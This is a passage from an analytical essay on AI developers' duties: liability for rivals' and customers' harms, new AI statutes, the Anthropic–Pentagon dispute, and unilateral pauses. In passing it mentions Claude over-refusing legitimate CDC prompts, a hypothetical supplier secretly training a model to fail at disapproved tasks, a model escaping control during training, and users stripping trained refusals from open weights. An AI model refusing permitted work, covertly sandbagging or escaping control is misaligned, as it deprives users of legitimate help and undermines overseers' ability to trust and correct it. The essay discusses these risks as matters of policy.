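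Lior favours a narrow duty for cases like this, in which software flagged the conversations and people reviewed them, but she sees serious obstacles. Even trained therapists find violence hard to predict, and a company with millions of users would raise many false alarms. A broad duty could encourage companies to spy on their users, or to stop monitoring them to avoid learning anything that would oblige them to act. But a chatbot company owes its users less confidentiality than a therapist owes a patient, which makes a duty to warn easier to justify.

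### When the harm comes from a rival's model

None of this gives A much of a duty to prevent harm caused through a rival, B. A has no special relationship with B or with the hospitals that B's users might attack, and it has not entrusted B with anything. Under the general rule, A need not warn the hospitals, offer its filters to B or call the government.

The closest precedent may be the California Supreme Court's *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), which involved asbestos on warships. The court held that a manufacturer of equipment for the ships was not liable for harm caused by other manufacturers' products, even though sailors had encountered those products together with its equipment. A manufacturer may still be liable if its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or if it participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use of the products.

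These exceptions could matter in AI, where developers often build on each other's work. If B made its model by modifying one that A had published, a victim could argue that A's product contributed substantially. The same argument might work if B's hacking agent relied on a model running on A's servers. The argument would be much weaker if B had only read A's research papers and trained its own model from scratch, because A would not have supplied any part of the product that did the harm.

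Neither *Brown* nor *O'Neil* concerned AI, and courts outside California don't have to follow them. But a plaintiff trying to hold one developer liable for another's wholly independent model would be asking a court to break with a well-established rule.

### Could a promise to protect everyone create a duty?

Someone who volunteers to protect others can acquire a duty that they would not otherwise have had. Section 324A of the Restatement deals with people who undertake to provide services to another, for payment or for free, that they should recognize as necessary to protect a third person. They are liable if they carry out the undertaking carelessly and physical harm results, provided that at least one further condition holds:

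- their carelessness increased the risk
- they had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the third person
- the harm occurred because the other party or the victim relied on them

Many states follow this rule. The Georgia Supreme Court called it the majority rule when adopting it in *Huggins v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Company* (1980).

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that they want AI to go well for everyone, whoever builds it. These statements are a weak basis for arguing that either company undertook to protect the public from every developer's models. Kansas courts require evidence that a defendant acted affirmatively to assume an obligation, or intended to provide services for another's benefit, and a mission statement alone shows neither. The public is also a very large group to owe a duty to. In *Roe v. Kansas Dept. of SRS*, a state agency owed its statutory duty to investigate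 child abuse to the public at large rather than to individuals, although it could take on a duty to a particular person through an affirmative act or agreement. It would be odd for a mission statement to create a wider duty to individuals than that statute did.

The argument for a legal duty is much stronger when a company offers a specific service. Suppose company A promises to test company B's next model for free, and B dismisses its own testers because it trusts A. If A then tests carelessly and misses an obvious danger, a victim could cite B's reliance in a claim against A. A might face a similar claim if it promised to warn a group of hospitals about new attacks and they cancelled another warning service as a result.

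A duty that arises from an undertaking extends only as far as the undertaking. Advocate's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant* sets out California's elements for this duty, which come from *Artiglio v. Corning*, a dispute over silicone breast implants. The court rejected a claim against Dow Chemical, which had helped an affiliated company with earlier research on the toxicity of silicones. By the same reasoning, sharing safety research with a rival doesn't make a developer responsible for whatever the rival later builds.

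The law is slightly awkward here because a developer may have to pay damages if it helps rivals with safety carelessly, but faces no liability if it ignores their safety altogether. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against helping, but the developer can limit the risk by stating clearly what it will do and then doing it properly.

### A careless industry is no excuse

A court also considers what rival developers do when it judges a developer's conduct. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost barges of coal in a storm that their crews could have avoided if they had heard the weather reports. Like most tugs at the time, they had no working radio receivers. Judge Learned Hand found the owners at fault anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution. Kierans and colleagues explain the result by comparing the modest cost of a radio with the value of the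 lost cargo.

Common practice is still evidence of what is reasonable, so a developer can tell a jury that its safeguards were as good as anyone's, but it can't expect that argument to decide the case. The same applies to competitor clauses. If Anthropic lowered a safeguard because a rival lacked it, its policy might permit the decision, but a jury could still find the decision negligent.

A could also cite B's carelessness in its defense, arguing that A's customer would have carried out the same attack with B's model anyway, so A's own carelessness made no difference. This argument concerns causation rather than how careful A should have been. Its strength would depend on how good B's model was and how easily the customer could get it.

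*The T.J. Hooper* also gives a careful developer some indirect influence over its rivals. If A shows that a cheap filter stops most attacks, a plaintiff suing B can use A's filter as evidence of what B could have done. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, can also influence negligence cases. But the victim still has to sue B, and A has no legal duty to provide the evidence.

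### What the new AI statutes add

Ramakrishnan doesn't think lawsuits are enough. A developer that investigates a danger creates evidence that plaintiffs can use against it, so the threat of liability may discourage the research and disclosure that everyone else depends on. He wants regulators or neutral experts to check developers' work before anyone gets hurt. The main statutes passed so far partly meet this goal.

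The European Union's AI Act has the widest scope. A provider of a general-purpose model, which can perform many different tasks, must normally keep technical documentation and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. The Act exempts free and open-source models from both duties unless they are among the most capable. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Systemic risks include large-scale harm that spreads along the chain of companies that adapt, sell and use a model.

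A developer's duties therefore continue once customers have its model, although customers take on duties too. A business that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or sells it under its own name, can legally become its provider, and the original provider must then give that business the information it needs. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act, sets out the details, including safety frameworks, tests and monitoring after release. Neither the Act nor the Code requires a provider to assess or fix a competitor's independently built model.

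California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a broader liability rule. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the bill would have created or codified a duty of reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million. That duty would still have covered only the risks from a developer's own models.

SB 53, which California adopted instead, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. In a passage Ramakrishnan quotes, the legislature found that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" with their own models. This is close to the view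 that a developer's duty covers only its own systems, although the legislature's aim was a safer industry.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires safety frameworks and incident reports, and its duties likewise concern the developer's own models. An incident report may help the state protect people from similar failures elsewhere, but the developer doesn't have to look for those failures.

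Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer regulators to focus on the whole company rather than individual models. A regulator could then examine how a developer guards its algorithmic secrets, or whether it watches for sabotage by its own staff. This would catch dangers that a test of a finished model misses, but it too covers only the company's own activities. Proposals for federal legislation raise the separate question of whether a developer should seek rules for all its rivals.

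### Leverage under the UN Guiding Principles

International human rights standards go further than tort law. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. The principles are not legally binding on companies, but companies are expected to look into harm connected with their business and respond to it. What a company should do depends on its connection to the harm.

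If a developer's staff use its model to spy on journalists, the developer causes the harm and should stop and make amends. If the developer removes a safeguard so that a police force can track dissidents, it contributes to the harm the police cause. It should then stop contributing, use its leverage over the police to reduce the remaining harm, and help to provide a remedy. Leverage means the ability to change another party's harmful conduct.

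Even if a developer did nothing to encourage the abuse, the harm may still be directly linked to its product through a business relationship, for example if the police break its terms of use and track dissidents with an ordinary model. The developer should then use whatever leverage it has. If it has too little, it should try to gain more, perhaps by offering training or working with other suppliers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account any harm this might do. These responsibilities go considerably further than what an American court would normally require, and they apply to government customers as well as private ones.

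These responsibilities normally don't extend to harm caused by a rival. Developer A does not cause the harm that developer B's model does, and does not contribute to it just by selling a different model. The harm is also not linked to A's products through a business relationship, because such relationships cover partners, members of the value chain and others directly linked to a company's operations, products or services, but not companies that only share its market.

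John Ruggie, the Harvard professor who drafted the principles, deliberately excluded influence as a basis for responsibility because he thought it unreasonable to hold companies responsible for everyone they might be able to influence. A company's leverage, meaning its ability to put pressure on others, determines what it can do about a harm to which it is already connected, but does not create that connection.

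But some rivals are also business partners. Google, for instance, competes with Anthropic and sells it computing power. If Anthropic's models harmed people while running on Google's machines, Google might have a direct link to the harm through its service, and so a reason to use its leverage. The same could be true of a developer that licenses a model to a competitor. The OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which governments updated in 2023, use the same distinctions and expect companies to examine the risks connected with their technology, so they lead to much the same answer about rivals.

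### What a company's directors may weigh

The rules above allow a developer to do more for the industry than they require, but its shareholders might object to the expense. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can generally spend money on other people's safety if they can connect the spending to shareholders' long-term interests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a form of company whose directors must also consider interests other than those of shareholders.

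Under Delaware law, these directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. That is broad enough to justify giving safety tools to competitors or paying for independent research, but the law doesn't require directors to pursue the benefit in any particular way. It protects their decision if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and choose something that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve.

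OpenAI's directors face a stricter rule on safety and security. When Delaware's attorney general accepted the company's restructuring in 2025, she required the directors of its new public benefit corporation to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on those questions. The requirement makes it harder for them to cite profits as a reason for neglecting safety, but it doesn't specify how much they must do about rivals.

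Members of the public can't enforce the balancing duty in either company, even if they are among the people it is meant to benefit. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue. Before Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, its shareholders needed 2% of the company between them. Now they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Scripps News reports that Anthropic's value has settled at around $1.3 trillion, so 2% would be about $26 billion. Many more investors can therefore bring a case, though the lenient test would make it hard to win. They could sue because the board had given humanity too much weight, as well as too little.

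The listing did not otherwise change what the directors must balance, but it gave them a share price to worry about and exposed the company to lawsuits from public investors if it misleads them about its safety work. Soon after the listing, Amodei acknowledged that holding back new models had led to "costly delays". Delaware law gives the directors wide discretion to accept such costs, but investors who dislike the decision can sell their shares.

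## How far can a developer control what customers and governments do with its models?

A developer has more legal responsibility for harm done by its customers than for harm done by its rivals, partly because it has some power over its customers. That power varies a great deal. A developer can usually stop a small business from abusing its model, but a government may be able to replace or punish a developer that tries to stop it.

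### The means of control

Company A, the developer with the hacking model, requires every customer to accept a usage policy, a list of things they promise not to do. The policy gives A grounds to act against anyone who breaks it, but someone who plans to attack a hospital will accept it anyway.

A developer can check who is asking before it opens an account. It might ask for proof of identity, the name of an employer and a reason for using the model. These checks keep out people who can't provide this information, but the developer learns little from them about what an approved customer will do later. A banned customer may also come back, as OpenAI says the Tumbler Ridge attacker did.

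Refusals trained into the model don't depend on knowing who the customer is. A trains the model until it reliably declines to write cyberattacks on hospitals, whoever asks. But the model has little besides the user's words to go on. A hospital's security tester and a criminal may type the same request, and the criminal can break the job into innocent-looking pieces. If A broadens the refusals to catch such tricks, it blocks more legitimate work. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

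A developer can also monitor what customers do. Anthropic has safeguards on commercial Claude that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes interrupt it. Monitoring can reveal a pattern across many requests that individually look harmless, but it requires access to customers' traffic, which banks, hospitals and armies have good reasons to keep private.

Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, so the developer can add limits that fit the customer, such as a rule that a person must approve each simulated attack. A court can enforce these terms, but the developer first has to find out that the customer broke them.

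A's last resort is to cut the customer off, and this threat gives the usage policy much of its force. However, A will normally do this only after the abuse has begun, and the customer can then go to B. Cutting off a customer may also hurt people who did nothing wrong, for example if the customer is a chain of hospitals that relies on the model.

### When the model leaves the developer's machines

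Most of these means work only while the model runs on computers the developer controls. If A publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy without an account, and A sees none of the requests. The licence may forbid attacks, but A will struggle to find out who is breaking it. The trained refusals come with the copy, but users can train them away or get round them, as Anthropic's researchers did in most of their simulated attempts on GLM-5.3. If A later discovers that the model is more dangerous than its tests suggested, it can warn people but can't recall the copies.

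Someone who steals the weights gets the same freedom without agreeing to a licence, and A may not know who they are.

A model installed on a customer's own systems falls somewhere in between. One example is Claude Gov, the version Anthropic built for national security agencies. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, and cannot change or shut down a model once it is installed. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was "a purely contractual limit".

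| Means of control | Model served from the developer's machines | Claude Gov on military systems | Weights published or stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy and contract | Binding, and the developer can look for breaches | Binding, but Anthropic cannot see breaches | A licence that is hard to enforce; a thief has agreed to nothing |
| Account checks | The developer decides who gets in | The customer decides which of its staff get in | None |
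| Trained refusals | The developer can strengthen them or add filters | Fixed until the customer installs a new model | Users can remove them |
| Monitoring | The developer can watch and intervene | The system records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see | None |
| Withdrawal of access | Immediate | Anthropic can withhold only future models | None |

So when Anthropic told the American military that it could not use Claude for certain purposes, it was relying largely on the military's promise.

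### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. But the terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

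In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered similar wording to be added to all the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

Anthropic said that frontier AI was not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the department had not accepted its offer to work together on reliability. On surveillance, Amodei told the department that existing law was not written to address some of what AI makes possible. For instance, software could combine scattered records into a profile of almost anyone, even if the government obtained each record lawfully.

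An American military operation on 3 January to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, made matters worse. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports claimed that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defense contractor, about Claude's role in the operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei assured the department that he had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

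### From the deadline to the courts

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it.

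Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The company said the department's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on either use (Fortune, 2026). Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance, DW reported. If that is true, the dispute was more about who would have the final say than about a planned programme.

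On 27 February, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments that depended on it up to six months to comply. Hegseth then announced the label, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and barred anyone who does business with the military from any commercial activity with the company. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it supported every lawful national security use except the two in dispute.

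Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

The litigation is complicated because Hegseth had used two laws, and challenges under them go to different courts. One is a procurement provision, section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. The officials had also dropped their original claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude in the middle of an operation. Lin stressed that the department was free to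 choose another supplier but could not retaliate against a critic.

The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, that court refused to suspend the label. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with military supplies during a war. On 25 September, they upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority noted that the 2018 law covers a risk from "any person", not just an adversary, and held that it doesn't require a bad motive. In the judges' view, Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do each time it trains a new version, and the department can't keep using old versions forever.

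The two courts read some of the same evidence very differently. Lin saw nothing sinister in the CDC's trouble with Claude, which Anthropic had fixed. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Washington majority treated it as a sign that Claude might refuse to cooperate when lives were at stake. The majority also thought the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, rather than because of the company's public statements.

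On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Lin's order blocks the government-wide ban, but the 2018 law lets the department keep Claude out of its own supply chain.

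On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces part of the interview, in which he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two in the court record, so he was either describing other terms or overstating what Anthropic had refused.

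### What OpenAI and others agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal hours after Trump's order. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI accepts that the department may use its system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. But OpenAI does not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two closely resemble the uses Anthropic refused.

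OpenAI says it can check that the department respects these lines because the models run only in the cloud, behind safety systems that OpenAI operates and updates. It does not install the models on devices in the field, where they might guide a weapon. It claims that the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. But Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater" in a message to staff that the press obtained.

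Both companies had a commercial interest in the comparison, and both may have been partly right. Anthropic had a strict promise from the department but no way to check that it was kept. OpenAI has accepted looser general wording but, if its account is accurate, has kept the ability to monitor and intervene. It is unclear how much this ability would help in a real disagreement. If OpenAI blocked a request that its filters had flagged but the department's lawyers considered lawful, the department could accuse OpenAI of exactly what it feared from Anthropic, and with better evidence, since OpenAI really can change its safeguards while the model is in use.

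The department could also turn to other companies. By late February it had signed an agreement with Elon Musk's xAI and was close to one with Google, Common Dreams reported, citing the New York Times. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

### Did the refusal prevent anything?

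Anthropic's refusal did not immediately end the military's use of Claude. The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, and Michael did not say until November that the department was no longer using it for "war activities". None of this shows that anyone used Claude for the two prohibited purposes, which don't include ordinary support for a war.

It is harder to say whether the refusal prevented the two uses. The court record contains no evidence that the department has used any company's model for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous attacks. But this proves little, because such programmes would probably be secret, and the department may never have planned them. The department clearly still had suppliers after the refusal, so if the two uses are now off limits, that is because of the law, the department's own choices and whatever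 OpenAI and the others can enforce.

### The argument that states can go elsewhere

Some people draw a general conclusion from cases like this one:

1. If a developer refuses a state, the state can turn to another supplier, compel the developer, or build its own model.
2. So no developer controls what states do with AI.
3. So a developer's duty concerning state use stops at its own participation.

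The first premise is largely right about other suppliers, at least in the United States. But the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and three months into that period it was still testing replacements. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". A refusal can therefore delay a state by several months and leave it with a somewhat worse model, which matters if the use is urgent or the replacement is much worse. A state also can't avoid a limit by switching if every capable supplier insists on the same one.

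It is less certain that a government can compel a developer to supply the model it wants. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the courts did not have to decide whether the Act allows this. Claude also cannot be updated like ordinary software. Removing a trained refusal may mean training a new model, and the government would need the help of engineers who object to the task. The label was easier to use. It did not force Anthropic to supply anything, but it made refusing very expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm.

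Nothing in the dispute suggests that the American military was ready to build a frontier model itself. When it lost Claude, it went to three other companies. But open-weight models make it more realistic for a state to do without a developer, because it can download one, remove its refusals and run it on its own machines without asking anybody. If the best of these models are about half a year behind the frontier in cyber skills, a state that can wait may not need a frontier developer for cyber work. Sorting through personal records might require an even less capable model.

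The second premise holds if "control" means the power to guarantee an outcome, since no company had that power over the Defense Department. But a developer that can't stop a use can still influence it by delaying it, raising its cost or making it public.

The step to the third premise is the weakest, because people often have duties to help with outcomes they can't guarantee. A doctor who can't stop an epidemic may still have to report the first case. Moving from "no developer controls state use" to "its duty stops at its own participation" requires the further premise that a developer owes nothing where it can't be sure of success, and few people would accept that premise about their own lives. The argument does work against the most demanding grade of duty, answering for the outcome, since it would be harsh to blame Anthropic for whatever the Pentagon does with another company's model.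 But it doesn't rule out a developer's duty to do its share, such as warning the public or explaining to lawmakers what the technology makes possible.

The argument also does not excuse taking part. A developer that builds a surveillance system for a state is responsible for its own part in the surveillance, even if another company would have built one. Whether refusing does any good when a competitor will step in is a separate question, covered in the discussion of developers that hold back when others don't.

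### Can one refusal set terms for others?

Those who think Anthropic's stand mattered can point to OpenAI's red lines. The dispute had put surveillance and autonomous weapons in the headlines, so a rival that ignored these issues would have looked bad. OpenAI also asked the department to offer the same terms to all AI companies and told the government that it should not label Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. This evidence is suggestive at best, because OpenAI might have asked for the limits anyway, and xAI signed before Anthropic's final refusal.

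The case may also have made refusal harder for other suppliers. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the 2018 law may now be usable against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. If the ruling stands, a small developer with one large government contract would take a serious risk by refusing as Anthropic did.

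A refusal might still do good by prompting legislation. Both courts were deciding how the government may treat a supplier, so neither could settle whether the military may use AI to profile Americans or to fire weapons without a human decision. Only a law could settle that for every supplier. Amodei's complaint that surveillance law is out of date is an argument for changing the law, and a public refusal can at least alert legislators to the gap. But if Congress considers the question and leaves the law unchanged, a developer that keeps refusing can no longer claim to speak for the public.

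### Declining to take part and deciding for the state

The government's supporters have a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, speaks for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in the Washington case. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off a programme, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive. A supplier also sees little of the intelligence behind an operation. People who are glad Anthropic refused these two uses might feel differently if a supplier with other values refused to let its model help defend an ally.

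This argument is much stronger against some kinds of refusal than others. When Anthropic says that Claude isn't reliable enough to fire weapons, it is making a claim about its own product, which it knows better than the buyer does. An aircraft maker may likewise refuse to certify a plane for a manoeuvre that might tear off its wings. Anthropic's objection to domestic surveillance depends more on a political judgment, that some legal uses can still damage democracy. Elected officials have a better claim than Anthropic to make that judgment for the country, though they don't have the same claim to make Anthropic help.

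Amodei accepted much of this. He said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic was declining to take part, since it had stated its two limits in advance and the department could avoid them by buying elsewhere. Henderson called this "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked, and she thought the 2018 law was never meant to punish such enforcement.

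A supplier would come closer to deciding for the state if it judged operations one at a time, or secretly trained a model to fail at tasks it disapproved of. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, since the alternative was no exceptions. But the department had good reason to reject it, because it would have involved a company official in a military decision, possibly with only minutes to decide.

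Dependence also blurs the distinction. A supplier that refuses before signing leaves the state free to choose someone else. But if it withdraws during a war, when a replacement is six months away, it may in practice decide what the state can do in those months, even if it only meant to avoid taking part. A developer that wants to be free to decline should therefore state its limits before the customer depends on the model, and give the customer time to replace it. Anthropic did both. The department had approved Claude for its systems with the two limits in place, but still treated them as an attempt to take command.

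## Does it help if one company holds back while its rivals carry on?

A customer that Anthropic turns away can go to another supplier. Similarly, when a company holds back its own research, its rivals can carry on and may pick up its users, investors and staff. In February 2026 Anthropic gave this as its main reason for dropping its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell short.

### Anthropic's argument

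In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic argues roughly as follows:

1. The total risk of catastrophe depends on what all AI developers do, not just one.
2. If one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.
3. The developer that pauses loses its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit.
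4. So an unconditional promise to pause can make the world less safe.

Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument is therefore a forecast of how rivals, users and investors would react to a pause.

The total risk clearly depends on all developers, but one developer's share may still be large enough to matter.

### A worked example

Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, and a catastrophe at one doesn't change the chance of one at the others. The chance that all five avoid a catastrophe that year is 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 95.1%, which leaves a 4.9% chance that at least one causes a catastrophe. The figures are invented, but they make it possible to compare what the companies might do.

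| What happens | Calculation | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| All five carry on at 1% | 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup> | 4.9% |
| One cuts its own risk to 0.1% | 1 − 0.99<sup>4</sup> × 0.999 | 4.0% |
| All five halve their risk | 1 − 0.995<sup>5</sup> | 2.5% |
| One stops, and its users move to the other four, whose risk rises to 1.25% each | 1 − 0.9875<sup>4</sup> | 4.9% |
| One stops, and the other four stay at 1% | 1 − 0.99<sup>4</sup> | 3.9% |

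A developer that makes itself ten times safer removes less than a fifth of the total risk, while a much smaller improvement by all five developers removes half. Anthropic is therefore right that common standards matter more than one company's excellence. But a company can make itself ten times safer without anyone else's agreement, and cutting the yearly risk of a catastrophe by almost a percentage point is a large benefit.

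Whether stopping helps depends on how much of the risk shifts to the remaining developers. In the case where the total stays at 4.9%, each of them gains a quarter more users and, by assumption, a quarter more risk. That assumption is plausible for dangers that grow with use, such as bad medical advice, but less so for a model that escapes its developer's control during training, before it has any customers. If the danger is of the second kind and the rivals don't speed up, stopping brings the total down to 3.9%. A pause would make the world less safe only if it raised each rival's risk by more than about a quarter.

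The case for staying is stronger if the developer is already unusually careful. Suppose it has cut its risk to 0.1%, so that the total is 4.0%. If it stops and its users spread among the others, the total rises back to 4.9%, because those users have switched from a safe product to riskier ones. This is probably the best version of Anthropic's argument. But it depends on the company being much safer than its rivals, and no company is a neutral judge of that.

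The total risk also depends on whether the companies' failures are independent. If all five use the same flawed method, which will fail either for all of them or for none, the total risk is only 1%. One company's extra care then does not lower the total, since the other four would still fail together. If all five halve their risk, the total falls to 0.5%.

The example also assumes that safeguards don't drive users away and that developers don't learn from one another. If the careful developer's research helped the other four cut their risk by a tenth, the total would fall from 4.0% to 3.6%. Anthropic warns against pausing alone partly because that help would be lost.

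### Do the least careful set the pace?

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives some support to this part of the argument. It models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI is safe, so a level of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster.

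A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' skill, and the leader is ahead of the next team by *d*. If the leader takes care *s*, the next team can overtake it by taking slightly less care than *s* − *d*. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − *d* to that team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between teams. Overtaking is the better choice if *s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore raise its care to *d*/*e* without losing the race, or take full care if *d*/*e* is at least 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the limit is 0.3. If enmity falls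 to 0.5, the limit rises to 0.6, and the risk of disaster falls from 70% to 40%.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that having more teams and more enmity between them can both make a disaster more likely, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. To their surprise, they also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners that it might not have had otherwise.

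In this model, a team that takes more care than its lead allows loses to a less careful one. But the model has only one race and one winner, and nobody can enforce a rule on the teams. Taking care always slows a team down, and the losers never compete again. In the real industry, several companies sell similar models, and a company that is behind today may lead next year. Customers sometimes pay for safety, so taking care is less of a disadvantage. The model is most relevant to a final race to build an AI so powerful that whoever builds it first gains a permanent advantage, and less relevant to how much a company would lose by releasing its next product six weeks late.

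The effect of a pause also depends on the company's position. If a mid-ranked company stops, its rivals lose little. But Amodei concedes that a company at the front accelerates the whole field, so a pause by the leader should slow the field somewhat. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead over competitors fits this reasoning. Such a pause uses up part of the lead but doesn't immediately put a careless rival in front.

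### What does a company lose by pausing?

A company that stops training new models can still sell and study the ones it has, so it loses its ability to do safety research gradually. After a year, its researchers might be studying models that few people still use, with less revenue to pay for the work. Some researchers might leave for a company with newer models.

A company's influence may outlast its lead. Amodei thinks a company can pull its rivals towards better practice even when it isn't ahead, though less powerfully. A pause might even add to that influence. Williams and Freund argue that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal that it took the risks seriously, and could have prompted action on the collective problem. A company that reports a high risk but goes ahead anyway is unlikely to get the same reaction.

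However, Anthropic has reason to doubt that the signal would be clear. The evidence it had planned to show competitors and governments fell into what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't establish that the risk is high. Slower laboratory studies have also been inconclusive, partly because more powerful models are available by the time a study ends. A company that paused on such evidence might persuade nobody and still fall behind its rivals.

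One reader commenting on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the change, found this unconvincing, arguing that Anthropic could hardly expect a consensus to form before it had taken a public step that involved greater sacrifice. The disagreement is hard to settle unless someone tries a pause.

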